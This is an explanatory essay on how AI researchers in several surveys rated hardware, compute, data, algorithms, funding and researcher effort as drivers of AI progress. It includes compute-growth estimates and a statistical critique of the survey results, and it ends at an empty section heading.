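# How AI researchers in surveys rated hardware and compute as drivers of progress

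## Compute, hardware prices, algorithms and data as inputs to AI progress

Since 2012, several research groups have surveyed people who work on artificial intelligence about what drives progress in their field, particularly how much computing hardware contributes compared with better algorithms, more data, more money and more researchers. The computing power used in leading AI systems has grown quickly for years. While that growth lasts, forecasters will expect too little progress if they underrate the contribution of computing power and too much if they overrate it. Overrating it will also make them too quick to predict a standstill when money or chips run short.

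An input is anything that AI progress draws on, and lists of inputs differ. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) uses three: algorithms, data and computing power. Musser, Gelles and colleagues (2023), who surveyed AI researchers for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, add talented people. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), by the research group AI Impacts, uses five: researcher effort, the cost of hardware, work on datasets, funding and algorithmic progress. Some inputs on the longer lists contribute to others. Funding pays for chips and salaries, and researchers find algorithms and assemble datasets, so someone who credits "funding" and someone who credits "hardware" may be describing the same events.

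Data are the examples a system learns from, such as labelled photographs, text, or the games that a game-playing program plays in simulation. Algorithms are the design of the model and the procedure by which it learns. Algorithmic progress means better methods that reach the same performance with less computation or less data. Compute is the amount of calculation, which researchers count in floating-point arithmetic operations (FLOP). Training compute is the compute used to train one model. It excludes the compute used to run the finished model for its users, which can be much larger in total.

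OpenAI estimated the compute used to train AlexNet, the image-recognition system whose success in 2012 set off the wave of interest in deep learning. It took about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps for one pass of one image through the network, counted each step as two operations, and tripled the result because learning from an image takes more work than classifying it. The network went through its training set of 1.2 million images 90 times, which brings the total to a little under 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. Data and compute are not fully separate inputs in this calculation, because doubling the number of images doubles the operations needed for training.

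The petaFLOP/s-day is a larger unit that is convenient for large models. It equals 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, the number a machine performs in a day at a thousand trillion operations per second. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) says an ordinary laptop would need about a year to perform that many, and several thousand years to perform the 3,640 petaFLOP/s-days that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took in 2020.

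### Three things that "hardware" can mean

When a researcher credits progress to "hardware", the word may refer to cheaper computing, to more money spent on computing, or to the larger amount of computing that results. A simple identity connects them:

training compute = spending × operations per dollar

Lohn and Musser estimated that a lab renting Google's AI chips paid about $450 per petaFLOP/s-day if the chips ran at their advertised top speed. At that price, the compute to train GPT-3 would cost about $1.65 million. They considered $4.6 million more realistic, since their own figure assumed low prices and chips that never idle. A lab that wanted ten times GPT-3's compute could pay ten times as much immediately, wait for the price to fall tenfold and pay the same amount, or wait for the price to halve and pay five times as much.

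Hardware price-performance, the number of operations a dollar buys, has improved steadily but not very fast. Lohn and Musser cite estimates that it doubled about every 2.3 years from the 1940s on, but only every three to five years in the decade before they wrote. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that it has improved by 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years, with most of the gain coming in a burst as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Chips have become more expensive, but each operation has become cheaper. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, adjusted for inflation, but does roughly 200 times the work. How much the price per operation has fallen depends on the type of operation. Lohn and Musser found that the price of full-precision arithmetic barely fell after 2017, because manufacturers had achieved their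 gains by letting chips calculate with fewer digits.

Spending has grown much faster than operations per dollar. The cost of training leading models rises 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Multiplying that by the 1.49-fold yearly gain in operations per dollar gives about 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch AI measures directly. This is only a rough check because the rates cover slightly different periods, but on these numbers higher spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth and cheaper computing for the rest. Epoch AI also attributes most of the growth since 2010 to increased spending. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure of all kinds in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

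Epoch AI also breaks the growth in training compute into three physical factors. It finds that since 2018, the speed of the chips in leading training runs has risen about 1.4-fold a year, the number of chips about 1.7-fold, and the length of the run about 1.5-fold. Chip speed is also distinct from price, since a faster chip may cost more.

Some of the surveys asked about hardware prices and others about compute. Treating both as questions about "hardware" can make their results seem to disagree when they may not. A researcher could consistently believe that compute drove most of the past decade's progress and that falling chip prices drove little of it.

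### How fast training compute has grown

Growth this large is easier to describe in doublings. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by about a thousand, and twenty by about a million. On a logarithmic scale, each doubling covers the same distance, so 10 is halfway between 1 and 100. AI Impacts used this kind of scale in the wording of a survey question.

OpenAI reported in May 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. Had it doubled every two years, the pace of Moore's law for microchips, it would have grown sevenfold. OpenAI found that training compute had roughly followed that two-year pace from 1959 to 2012. Chips designed for AI explained part of the faster growth after 2012, but the company thought the main causes were that researchers kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to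 pay for them.

The end point of that famous figure is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Epoch AI excluded it as an outlier in a 2024 analysis, because most of its compute went into simulating games and because it and a sibling program together skewed the overall trend. Epoch AI's current table gives AlphaGo Zero only about 1,400 times AlexNet's compute, presumably because it counts those games differently. The early pace does not depend on this one program, though. Google's translation system of September 2016 has 14,000 times AlexNet's compute in the same table, which over exactly four years also works out to a doubling every three and a half months.

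The pace did not last. Lohn and Musser extended the 3.4-month doubling trend and found that by June 2026 a single training run would cost more than the output of the US economy. If operations per dollar doubled every two years, the date moved only to May 2027. They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, if it had not already. It had already broken, because a model of about a million petaFLOP/s-days was due by the end of 2021 on their trend line, and the first models of that size in Epoch AI's data came out in February 2025.

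Growth continued at a lower rate after 2018. Epoch AI estimated that compute grew about 4.2-fold a year, with a plausible range of 3.6 to 4.9, among models that ranked in the top ten by compute when they appeared. It tentatively explains the slowdown by noting that early experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so labs could scale up quickly until they needed large, purpose-built clusters. In its latest figures, from November 2026, Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four- to sixfold. Fivefold growth is a doubling every 5.2 months.

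Over five years, compute would grow 100,000-fold at the old estimate of roughly tenfold a year, which came from OpenAI, but about 3,000-fold at the new estimate of fivefold a year. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, a billion times as many as AlexNet, or 30 doublings in under 13 years.

### Effective compute

Training compute leaves out algorithmic progress, while effective compute combines the two. Suppose a lab trains one model with 100 units of compute, then trains the next with 200 units and a better method that needs half as much compute for the same result. The old method would have needed 400 units to do as well, so effective compute has grown fourfold, with one doubling from the extra compute and one from the better method. Because these doublings add up, later studies can divide progress between compute and algorithms.

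METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, defines the growth in effective compute between an earlier and a later model more exactly. It is the factor by which the earlier model's developers would have had to increase their compute to match the later model using the algorithms they had at the time, given about three months to adapt those algorithms to the larger scale.

It is hard to define when two models "match". Researchers have often compared language models by how well they predict text, but METR points out that this misses gains from later stages of training, such as training to reason at length. METR's own definition relies on an imagined panel of experts who judge the economic value of the two models. This is reasonable, but it makes effective compute partly a matter of judgement, whereas training compute can be counted, though the count is often an estimate.

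The line between compute and algorithms is also not always clear. OpenAI attributes part of the large growth in training runs before 2018 to new methods that let thousands of chips work on one problem at the same time. Those methods were algorithmic advances, but they appear in the statistics as more compute. Two well-informed people asked to divide the credit may therefore classify them differently.

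### Four ways of asking researchers

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a poll from 2012 and 2013 in which respondents chose from 17 options the "research approaches that might contribute the most" to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as a machine able to do the work of "most human professions" no worse than a typical person does. The options included "Faster computing hardware" and "Large-scale datasets" alongside entries such as cognitive science and robotics, and respondents could select as many as they liked. The answers don't show how much respondents expected each option to contribute, since someone who expected hardware to supply half of what is needed and someone who expected it to supply a twentieth could both select it. The question was also about a distant goal, not the causes of progress so far.

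AI Impacts asked respondents to imagine that there had been half as much researcher effort, funding, algorithmic progress or work on datasets over the past decade, and to estimate how much less progress they would have expected. For hardware, it asked about prices. The cost of computing had fallen by a factor of 20 over some years, and respondents were to imagine that it had fallen only by a factor of 5, "around half as far on a log scale" (a factor of 5 is 2.3 doublings and a factor of 20 is 4.3). At unchanged spending, labs would have ended up with a quarter of the compute. But the question specified only the price, so respondents had to guess whether labs would have spent more to make up the difference or less because they got less for their money. This set of questions, referred to here as the halving question, comes from a series of surveys that AI Impacts and its collaborators ran in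 2016, 2022 and 2023 with nearly identical questions.

Other surveys asked researchers to respond to a claim or use a rating scale. CSET asked more than 400 researchers about compute's role in AI progress and how far a lack of it held back their own projects. These two questions can get different answers, because a researcher may think that compute drives the field but want another colleague more than additional compute. Surveys of language-processing researchers in 2022 and of AI researchers more widely in 2025 asked whether scaling, which means using more compute, more data and larger models with broadly the same methods, would be enough to reach a particular goal. A researcher who thinks scaling will not be enough may still consider it the most important input.

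Finally, a few studies have asked people to forecast an input to AI progress. In a small pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR surveyed eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in earlier tournaments. They estimated the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. These forecasts can eventually be checked, unlike judgments about how AI would have progressed over the past decade if chips had been more expensive.

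## Two small surveys: the 2012–13 Müller and Bostrom poll and a 2018 conference survey

### The 2012–13 poll

Between November 2012 and May 2013, Müller and Bostrom polled people who build AI systems or theorise about them. About 37% of respondents ticked faster computing hardware, making it fifth out of 17 options.

The respondents came from four groups. The largest group, 72 of the 111 people invited, attended two Oxford conferences in December 2012 on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the attempt to build machines with general instead of specialised abilities. Another 43 of 88 came from a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI. Most participants at that conference did no technical work, and many doubted that progress would be easy. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* describes them as a fairly even mixture of philosophers, computer scientists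 and others, judging by the list of speakers. The other two groups were more conventional AI researchers. They included 26 of about 250 members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which accepts only published researchers, and 29 of the 100 most cited living authors in the field. In all, 549 invitations produced 170 responses, though Müller and Bostrom counted anyone in two groups twice. About two thirds of the responses came from conferences that one or both of them organised or hosted.

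Respondents could select any number of approaches that might contribute most to HLMI. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have specified whether "most human professions" in the definition of HLMI meant most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do.

Respondents chose cognitive science most often, at 47.9%. Integrated cognitive architectures, which combine faculties such as memory and reasoning in one program, and algorithms borrowed from computational neuroscience each got 42.0%. Artificial neural networks followed with 39.6%, faster hardware with 37.3%, large datasets with 35.5% and methods that nobody knows yet with 32.5%. Robotics got 4.1%.

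Müller and Bostrom put this question first to get people to think about what HLMI would involve before naming a date for it. They also wondered whether people who favoured a particular approach would expect a longer or shorter wait. They were not trying to measure the importance of hardware. They drew the options from many sources and wrote that the particular choices were "not of much significance".

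The ranking is also fragile. The percentages imply that about 67 respondents chose neural networks, 63 chose hardware and 60 chose datasets, so a handful of people could have reversed the order. The respondents were not a random sample of the field, but even if they had been, each figure would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Cognitive science is far enough ahead of hardware for the difference to be meaningful, but the entries from second to eighth place are too close to rank.

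Some of the ticks are hard to take at face value. About 30 people ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", but on the next question only seven said that the probability of HLMI would never reach 50%. So at least 23 people ruled out every method and then either gave a year for 50% probability or left that part blank.

The four groups differed significantly on only one option, whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain in software in enough detail to reproduce what it does. In the AGI group, 46% ticked it, while none of the most cited authors did. Müller and Bostrom published only the overall figure for hardware. The groups were so small that the AGI group and the most cited authors would have had to differ by about 20 points on hardware for the difference to be statistically significant, so the survey could have missed a sizeable disagreement.

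The average respondent ticked between four and five options and could not say how much each would contribute. Hardware was also an awkward item on the list because it is not a research approach. Some respondents might have left it unticked for that reason even if they thought fast chips were essential. Others might have ticked it because they expected whole brain emulation, which takes enormous amounts of computation. And "faster computing hardware" doesn't obviously cover higher spending on machines, which drove most of the later growth in compute.

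The approach that succeeded combined the fourth, fifth and sixth items on the list, which were neural networks, hardware and data. AlexNet, a neural network trained on a large set of images, appeared at the end of September 2012, several weeks before the first invitations went out. OpenAI notes that its training took five to six days on two graphics processors. Later systems used much more of all three. The survey listed the three separately, and respondents had no way to say that one would work only with the others. Ranking neural networks against hardware makes little sense if neural networks became useful when the hardware and data became available.

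Anyone who foresaw this combination would have ticked all three boxes. Based on the published totals, anywhere from zero to 35.5% of respondents could have done so. If the three choices were unrelated, it would be about 5%, or nine people. The individual answers would show the actual number. Müller and Bostrom wrote that they had put the raw data on the Thessaloniki conference's website, but the results page for the conference series, PT-AI, now only refers readers to the paper.

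Müller and Bostrom compared respondents' selections with their forecasts and found no relevant correlation. Respondents who ticked hardware did not expect HLMI noticeably sooner or later than the others.

### The 2018 conference survey

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed people at three conferences in the summer of 2018 for *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). By then, respondents could look at a graph of how much compute AI was using. Two of the conferences were large mainstream meetings in Stockholm, the International Conference on Machine Learning and the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. The third was a meeting in Prague on human-level AI, which included the 2018 edition of the AGI conference, an earlier edition of which Müller and Bostrom had polled. The researchers approached attendees at random and collected 406 email addresses. They received 203 responses,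 of which 164 were complete (119 from Stockholm and 45 from Prague). Their statistical models excluded seven of the 164, who worked in jobs such as sales, human resources and journalism.

Most of the survey asked when AI would be able to do various shares of people's paid tasks. The last two questions were about compute, and the paper only paraphrases them. Respondents saw OpenAI's plot of training compute, which at the time gave a doubling time of 3.5 months rather than the later figure of 3.4, and estimated the probability that the trend would continue for five years and for ten. On the same page, they rated how much AI progress would speed up if all researchers had unlimited computational resources.

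On the question about unlimited resources, 51.2% of respondents (84 people) expected the rate of progress to rise by 100% or more. Gruetzemacher and colleagues stress that respondents broadly agreed that the effect would be positive. But nearly half thought that even unlimited compute would not double the pace, presumably because they believed that something else, such as a shortage of ideas, data or time, would soon hold researchers back. The 51.2% figure is difficult to interpret because it combines respondents who expected a doubling with any who expected progress a hundred times as fast.

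Some evidence supported the sceptical half. OpenAI's post listed important recent results that had needed little compute. The Transformer, the 2017 network design behind modern language models, took 0.089 petaFLOP/s-days to train, about a twenty-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's total. Generative adversarial networks, a method for producing realistic images, took less than 0.006. A researcher in 2018 could reasonably think that unlimited chips would not have helped anyone find either idea much sooner. The Transformer's later history supports the opposite view, since labs got far more out of it by training it with more compute.

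Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked no matching question about data or talent, so the 51.2% doesn't show whether respondents considered compute more or less important than other inputs. Respondents might have expected a similar boost from unlimited high-quality data or from ten times as many good researchers. They had also just looked at a steep graph of compute growth, which may have made compute seem more important.

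### Ten more years of the 2018 trend

The other compute question was a forecast, and its outcome is now largely known. Gruetzemacher and colleagues combined the answers by taking medians, which put the probability that the trend would last ten more years above 75%. The probability for five years must therefore have been at least as high.

If compute doubles every 3.4 months, it doubles about 35 times in ten years and grows by a factor of about 42 billion. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the factor is about 21 billion. At the more recent rate of fivefold growth a year, it is about 10 million.

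*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018), which AI Impacts published on the day the Stockholm conferences opened, put the cost of the AlphaGo Zero experiment at about $10 million. A technology company willing to spend $20 billion on one experiment could keep up with the trend for about four years, and a US government willing to spend 1% of national output could do so for five or six. Carey concluded that the trend could last between 3.5 and 10 years, but the upper end required both government spending on that scale and new hardware that made computing a thousand times cheaper than the usual improvement would.

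In aggregate, the survey's respondents thus gave odds of better than three to one to something that Carey considered barely possible. If computing became ten times cheaper every four years, the faster of the two rates that Carey considered, an experiment 42 billion times the size of AlphaGo Zero would cost about $1.3 quadrillion, more than 60 times the annual output of the US economy in 2018. OpenAI was more cautious than the respondents. It thought the trend could continue for "several more years" and warned against confidence that the trend would stop in the short term, but it also wrote that cost would eventually be a limit. Greg Brockman of OpenAI told a congressional hearing that the company expected the trend to continue for five more years.

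How far growth fell short depends on the starting point. By OpenAI's count, AlphaGo Zero had used the most compute of any model as of mid-2018, at 1,860 petaFLOP/s-days, or 1.6 × 10²³ operations. Epoch AI now gives a much lower figure for AlphaGo Zero, and the pre-survey model with the most compute in its table is ResNeXt, an image-recognition network, at 8.7 × 10²¹ operations. The table below uses both starting points, and its last row assumes that compute grows fivefold a year after Grok 4.

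| Years after July 2018 | Growth on the 2018 trend | Largest known model | Growth since AlphaGo Zero | Growth since ResNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200,000-fold | GPT-4 | 130-fold | 2,400-fold |
| 7 | 27 million-fold | Grok 4 | 3,100-fold | 57,000-fold |
| 10 | 42 billion-fold | (projection) | 390,000-fold | 7 million-fold |

The largest known model was at least 85 times too small for the trend after five years, and at least 450 times too small after seven. The ten years don't end until the summer of 2028, but the trend has no realistic chance of recovering. According to Epoch AI, Grok 4 was still the largest known training run in September 2026. A lab would need to have trained a model with at least 15,000 times as much compute as Grok 4 to be back on the trend in December 2026. Labs may have larger models that outsiders don't know about, but surely not that much larger.

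The trend may already have ended when the respondents saw it. According to *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021), the compute of the largest training run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after about ten doublings in the three years before. A commenter objected that an earlier estimate for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, would have roughly fit the trend, but that estimate was about 20 times the figure Epoch AI now lists. The break looks less abrupt when measured from ResNeXt. GPT-3, released two years later, used 36 times as much compute, compared with about 130 times if the trend had continued.

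The respondents may have understood "the trend" loosely, as rapid exponential growth. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe it both as the trend that OpenAI identified and as continuing exponential increases in computational resources. On the loose reading, the forecast has done well so far, because training compute has kept growing several-fold a year. But the plot shown to the respondents had a particular slope, which was what made it remarkable. If they meant that compute would keep growing at that rate, which is the more natural reading, they expected far too much growth.

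They may also have extended a straight line without working out what it implied. The plot had a logarithmic scale, so ten more years of the trend would take up less than twice the space of the previous six, with nothing to show that this meant a quadrillion-dollar experiment. Some respondents were also careless with probabilities in general. Of the 157 people whom Gruetzemacher and colleagues classed as experts, 41 gave a probability of exactly 0% or 100% to at least one of four near-term events, such as the arrival of highly automated cars by the end of 2019.

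Someone can expect a large increase in compute without thinking that compute matters a lot. AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* made this point about OpenAI's graph, arguing that if compute had been growing faster than people realised, each doubling had produced less progress than they thought. The survey's other answers fit either view of how much compute matters. The median respondent thought that AI could feasibly do 21.5% of paid human tasks in 2018 and would be able to do 60% in ten years. The median forecast gave AI an even chance of being able to do 90% of tasks in 25 years. These forecasts are bold, but modest for someone who expects 42 billion times as much compute by 2028. Either the respondents thought that extra compute would bring small returns or, more probably, few had calculated the total increase.

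## The AI Impacts question of 2016, 2022 and 2023: what if each input had been halved?

Two years before Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran their survey, AI Impacts asked researchers about hardware alongside data, money and ideas. In the *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the median respondent thought that AI would have made only half as much progress over the previous decade if computing costs had fallen 5-fold instead of 20-fold. That survey was the first in the ESPAI series, which repeated the question in 2022 and 2023. Hardware ranked first or joint first in all three surveys, but respondents thought that halving any of the five inputs would have reduced progress considerably.

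### Who answered

ESPAI's respondents were working researchers with recent publications, so they represented the mainstream of the field much better than the people Müller and Bostrom polled. In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts invited authors from NeurIPS and ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. In 2023 it added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

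The 2016 survey had 352 respondents. In 2022, AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people, drawn from a random half of those who had published at the two conferences the year before, and received 738 responses (17%). For the 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses (15%). The researchers had first offered $50 to one small pilot group and nothing to another. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so they offered everyone the money. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods puts the 2016 response rate somewhat above that of 2023.

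Most of the people invited did not answer, which could bias the results if their views differed from those of respondents. For the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents to the 2023 survey. People working in industry were only 61% as common among the respondents. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as invited authors in general. The shortage of industry researchers could particularly affect the hardware answers, because company labs usually have the most computing power and their staff see what it achieves. The paper compares industry and academic researchers' views on the risks of advanced AI, but not on the causes of progress.

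To keep the questionnaire short, AI Impacts sent most questions to a random subset of respondents, between 5% and 50% of them according to the *FAQ*. Far fewer people therefore answered a given question than took the survey, but they are a fair sample of everyone who took part. In 2023, an average of 96% of those who saw a question answered it.

The comparison here covers the first three waves and leaves out two related surveys. Zhang and colleagues ran a follow-up in 2019, in which 524 of 2,652 invited authors took part. They reworded or altered many of the questions, and AI Impacts considers much of their data not directly comparable with its own. AI Impacts also ran a wave in 2024, with 1,580 respondents. Its questions have barely changed between waves, so the 2024 questionnaire probably asked about halved inputs too. But *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* introduces the results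 as expectations about the pace of progress and the nature and impacts of advanced AI, and does not mention what caused past progress.

### The five parts of the question

Respondents first read that "progress in AI capabilities" is an imprecise concept and were asked about "progress as you naturally conceive of it". In 2016, each respondent received three of five parts, chosen at random, and typed in the percentage of progress that would have been lost in each case.

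Four of the parts gave an example of what halving the input might mean. Half the researcher effort could mean 500 researchers instead of 1,000, of the same quality. Half the funding could mean an average lab budget of $10 million a year instead of $20 million. Half the work on data could mean half as many datasets, or substantially smaller or worse ones. Half the algorithmic progress could mean conceptual insights coming half as often.

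The hardware part instead compared a 20-fold fall in costs with a 5-fold fall, and the 2016 version specified the period as the last ten years.

AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* shows that respondents also saw examples of how to answer. Someone who thought progress was proportional to the number of researchers should write 50. Someone who thought it was proportional to the amount of computing a dollar buys should write 75, because a dollar would buy only a quarter as much after a 5-fold fall in price as after a 20-fold fall. All five parts also gave 20 as an example of a smaller loss, and the parts on data, funding and algorithms gave no other example. People answering the hardware part therefore saw a higher number than anyone else, which may have raised their answers.

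In the 2022 and 2023 surveys, AI Impacts changed the hardware part to refer to "the last n years" instead of the last ten. A 20-fold fall in ten years means that costs halve about every 2.3 years, which matches the long-run rate that Lohn and Musser cite. At the slower pace they give for the 2010s, a halving every three to five years, the same fall would take 13 to 22 years. The hardware part may therefore have covered a longer period than the other four, which kept to the past decade.

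### The answers

AI Impacts gives median answers for 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues published the 2023 answers as a chart and described the ranking in words, so the last column of the table shows only the order.

| Input | Median loss of progress, 2016 | Number of answers, 2016 | Median loss of progress, 2022 | Effect in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling cost of hardware | 50% | 64 | 60% | Largest |
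| Progress in algorithms | 50% | 59 | 50% | Among the two smallest |
| Work on training datasets | 40% | 71 | 50% | In between |
| Funding | 40% | 68 | 35% | In between |
| Researcher effort | 30% | 71 | 25% | Among the two smallest |

Each percentage estimates the effect of halving one input, so the percentages don't have to add up to 100%, as shares of credit would. They add up to 210% in 2016 and 220% in 2022. Suppose progress is proportional to compute multiplied by data. Halving either one would then halve progress, so a respondent who understood this would answer 50% for both. With three such inputs, the answers would add up to 150%. A respondent can therefore give high numbers to both hardware and algorithms.

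The medians are also fairly consistent with each other. Funding pays for researchers, among other things, so halving it should reduce progress at least as much as halving researcher effort. In both 2016 and 2022, the median loss was ten points higher for funding, even though somewhat different groups answered the two parts.

Researcher effort came last in both years. The median respondent in 2022 thought that a field with half as many equally good researchers would still have made three quarters of the progress. This makes sense if many researchers work on the same problems at once, because someone in a smaller field would still have found most of the important results.

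### Which differences exceed noise

The 2016 samples were small. The five parts received 333 answers, which at three parts per person implies about 111 people, just under a third of all respondents. Hardware received 64 answers, so the usual 95% confidence interval for its median runs roughly from the 24th lowest answer to the 41st. That would be about 12 points in either direction if the answers were spread evenly between 0 and 100, and perhaps 8 if they bunched more towards the middle.

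By this standard, the 20-point gap between hardware and researcher effort in 2016 is probably real, but the 10-point gaps separating hardware from data and funding could easily be due to chance.

The halving question probably drew more answers in 2022 than in 2016. Neighbouring questions about an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development, drew between 213 and 232 answers in 2016 and between 339 and 386 in 2022. If answers to the halving question rose in proportion, each part got about 90 to 120. With that many answers, hardware's leads of 35 points over researcher effort and 25 over funding are well outside the margin of error, but its lead of 10 over data and algorithms is not. The 2022 data therefore support a rough division into two groups, with hardware, algorithms and data above funding and researcher effort, but not a ranking within the upper group.

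No change between 2016 and 2022 clearly exceeds noise. Comparing two surveys combines the uncertainty of both, so a median would have to move by roughly 10 to 15 points to stand out. The medians for hardware and data each rose by 10 points, which is suggestive at best. Those for funding and researcher effort each fell by 5, and the median for algorithms did not change. Respondents also tend to give round numbers, so a median can jump from 50 to 60 when only a few people answer differently. The rise for hardware may reflect the large language models that appeared between the two surveys, but a difference of 10 points between samples of this size can't establish that.

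The 2023 result for algorithms is more surprising. They had tied with hardware in 2016 and were 15 points ahead of funding in 2022, but in 2023 they lost that lead and were one of the two inputs with the least effect. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had both appeared in the year before the October 2023 survey, and researchers may have concluded that labs were getting more from scale than from new ideas. The result may also reflect a change in who took the survey, since four of the six venues were new. Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the old and new venues gave very similar forecasts of when AI would reach various milestones, but their published comparison does not show whether the two groups agreed about the causes of progress.

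For 2016, AI Impacts also published correlations between the answers to different parts. In principle, these could separate people who thought every input mattered a lot from people who credited one input at the expense of the others. But each respondent saw only three of the five parts, so only about 33 people saw any given pair. In a sample of that size, a correlation as high as 0.3 could arise by chance.

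### How Grace and colleagues interpreted the results

Grace and colleagues conclude in their 2024 preprint that the 2023 respondents thought all five inputs had contributed substantially. They also conclude that the fairly even spread of answers "cuts against a common narrative" in which cheap computing is the dominant driver of AI progress.

The even spread is evidence against a strong version of that narrative, in which AI advanced because chips got cheaper and little else mattered. Respondents who believed that should have given a high number for hardware and low numbers for the rest, but the medians for data and algorithms in 2022 were both 50%. The spread is poor evidence against a weaker version, in which hardware matters most but the other four inputs also matter, because hardware still had the largest effect in 2023. The spread was also less even in some waves than in others. In 2022,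 the median loss for hardware was more than twice that for researcher effort.

The conclusion also applies only to the price of computing. Most of the growth in training compute came from higher spending, which the hardware part of the question did not ask about. Someone who thought that labs had advanced by buying far more chips, at prices that fell only slowly, would have expressed this mainly in the answer on funding. There is little sign that many respondents reasoned this way, since funding had the second-lowest median in 2022. Even so, the result is not evidence that researchers doubt the importance of compute.

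The journal version by Grace and colleagues presents the result more cautiously, moving it from the main text to an appendix and leaving out the sentence about the common narrative. It no longer states which inputs had the least effect, but it still reports that hardware had the most and that all five mattered.

### The answers of 0% and 100%

In both versions, Grace and colleagues warn that far more people than they expected answered 0% (halving the input would have made no difference) or 100% (there would have been no progress) for every input. They suspect that some respondents misunderstood the question.

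Some of these answers could be sincere. A researcher might believe that extra money had only bid up salaries, or that deep learning would never have taken off if chips had remained much more expensive. But it is hard to see why anyone would think that half as many new ideas would have produced no progress. Some respondents may have misread the question as asking how much progress would have remained. If so, those who thought that halving an input would have changed nothing would have written 100 instead of 0.

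Using medians gives only limited protection against this mistake. A median isn't affected by how high a few absurd answers are, but it does shift when answers move from the very bottom to the very top. If 10 respondents in 100 wrote 100 when they meant 0, the average would be 10 points too high. The median would be the answer that should have ranked 60th instead of 50th, so with evenly spread answers it would also be about 10 points too high. That error is as large as hardware's lead over data and algorithms in 2022. If people made the mistake equally often on all five parts, the ranking might stay the same, but the percentages would still be wrong.

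The researchers also could not screen out people who misunderstood the halving question. In the forecasting questions, people gave probabilities for three dates, and it is logically impossible for the probability to fall as the date gets later. Grace and colleagues discarded 555 forecasts from 206 people for this reason in 2023, about 7% of those who answered such questions. The halving question asked for a single number between 0 and 100, and any answer in that range is possible, so an answer alone could not show that someone had misread the question. Grace and colleagues excluded no answers to it in 2023, so the results include all the suspicious ones.

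AI Impacts had other ways to catch misunderstandings but made little use of them for the halving question. For its forecasts, it randomly gave respondents one of two phrasings, and in 2023 the date by which they gave HLMI an even chance of arriving was 17 years away under one and 34 under the other. Each part of the halving question had only one phrasing, so we can't tell how much a different one would have changed the answers. In 2016, the questionnaire gave some respondents an optional box for comments on how they had interpreted the halving question, and others a box for the considerations behind their answers. Going by the questionnaire's randomisation rules, each box went to about a tenth of the people who received the question, or roughly 11 people. Their comments might help explain some strange answers, but there would be too few to show how common any misreading was.

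## What the answers to the AI Impacts question can and cannot show

Even if every respondent had understood the halving question perfectly, the medians would be hard to interpret as a ranking of what matters most in AI. Hardware has the top median, but AI Impacts asked about much deeper cuts to some inputs than to others, and the hardware part left out the spending that paid for most of the growth in compute. The rough calculations below are not AI Impacts' own. They combine the wording of the question with published figures on how fast compute grew.

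### Why the percentages are not shares

The medians add up to 210% in 2016 and 220% in 2022. Because the total depends on how the inputs work together, rescaling the medians to 100% would give shares that mean little (for hardware, 24% of the credit in 2016 and 27% in 2022).

If each input added its own separate piece of progress, halving an input would remove half of that piece, and the five answers would add up to 50%. If halving any one of the five halved all progress, the answers would add up to 250%. The actual totals are near the upper end of this range, so respondents seem to have thought that the inputs depend heavily on each other.

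Respondents can't have meant the percentages to be multiplied together either. In 2016, the median respondent thought that progress would have been 70% as large with half the researcher effort and 60% as large with half the funding. Multiplying these by the medians for the other three inputs leaves 6% of the progress, or 5% with the 2022 medians. It is hard to believe that halving all five inputs would have reduced progress that much.

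The product is so low because the inputs overlap, and multiplying them counts some losses several times. *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) notes that people cause AI progress by designing the algorithms, and that studies of other technologies, such as clean energy, have used funding as a stand-in for effort. Halving funding would therefore leave fewer researchers, who would design fewer algorithms.

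Researcher effort and algorithmic progress are closely connected, since researchers produce the algorithmic ideas and also build datasets and systems. If half as many researchers had produced half as many ideas, halving researcher effort would have reduced progress at least as much as halving algorithmic progress. But the median loss from halving researcher effort was lower than that from halving algorithmic progress, by 20 points in 2016 and 25 points in 2022. The typical respondent apparently thought that half the researchers would still have found well over half of the ideas, so the low figure for researcher effort is compatible with a belief that ideas matter a great deal.

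### Halving an amount and halving its growth

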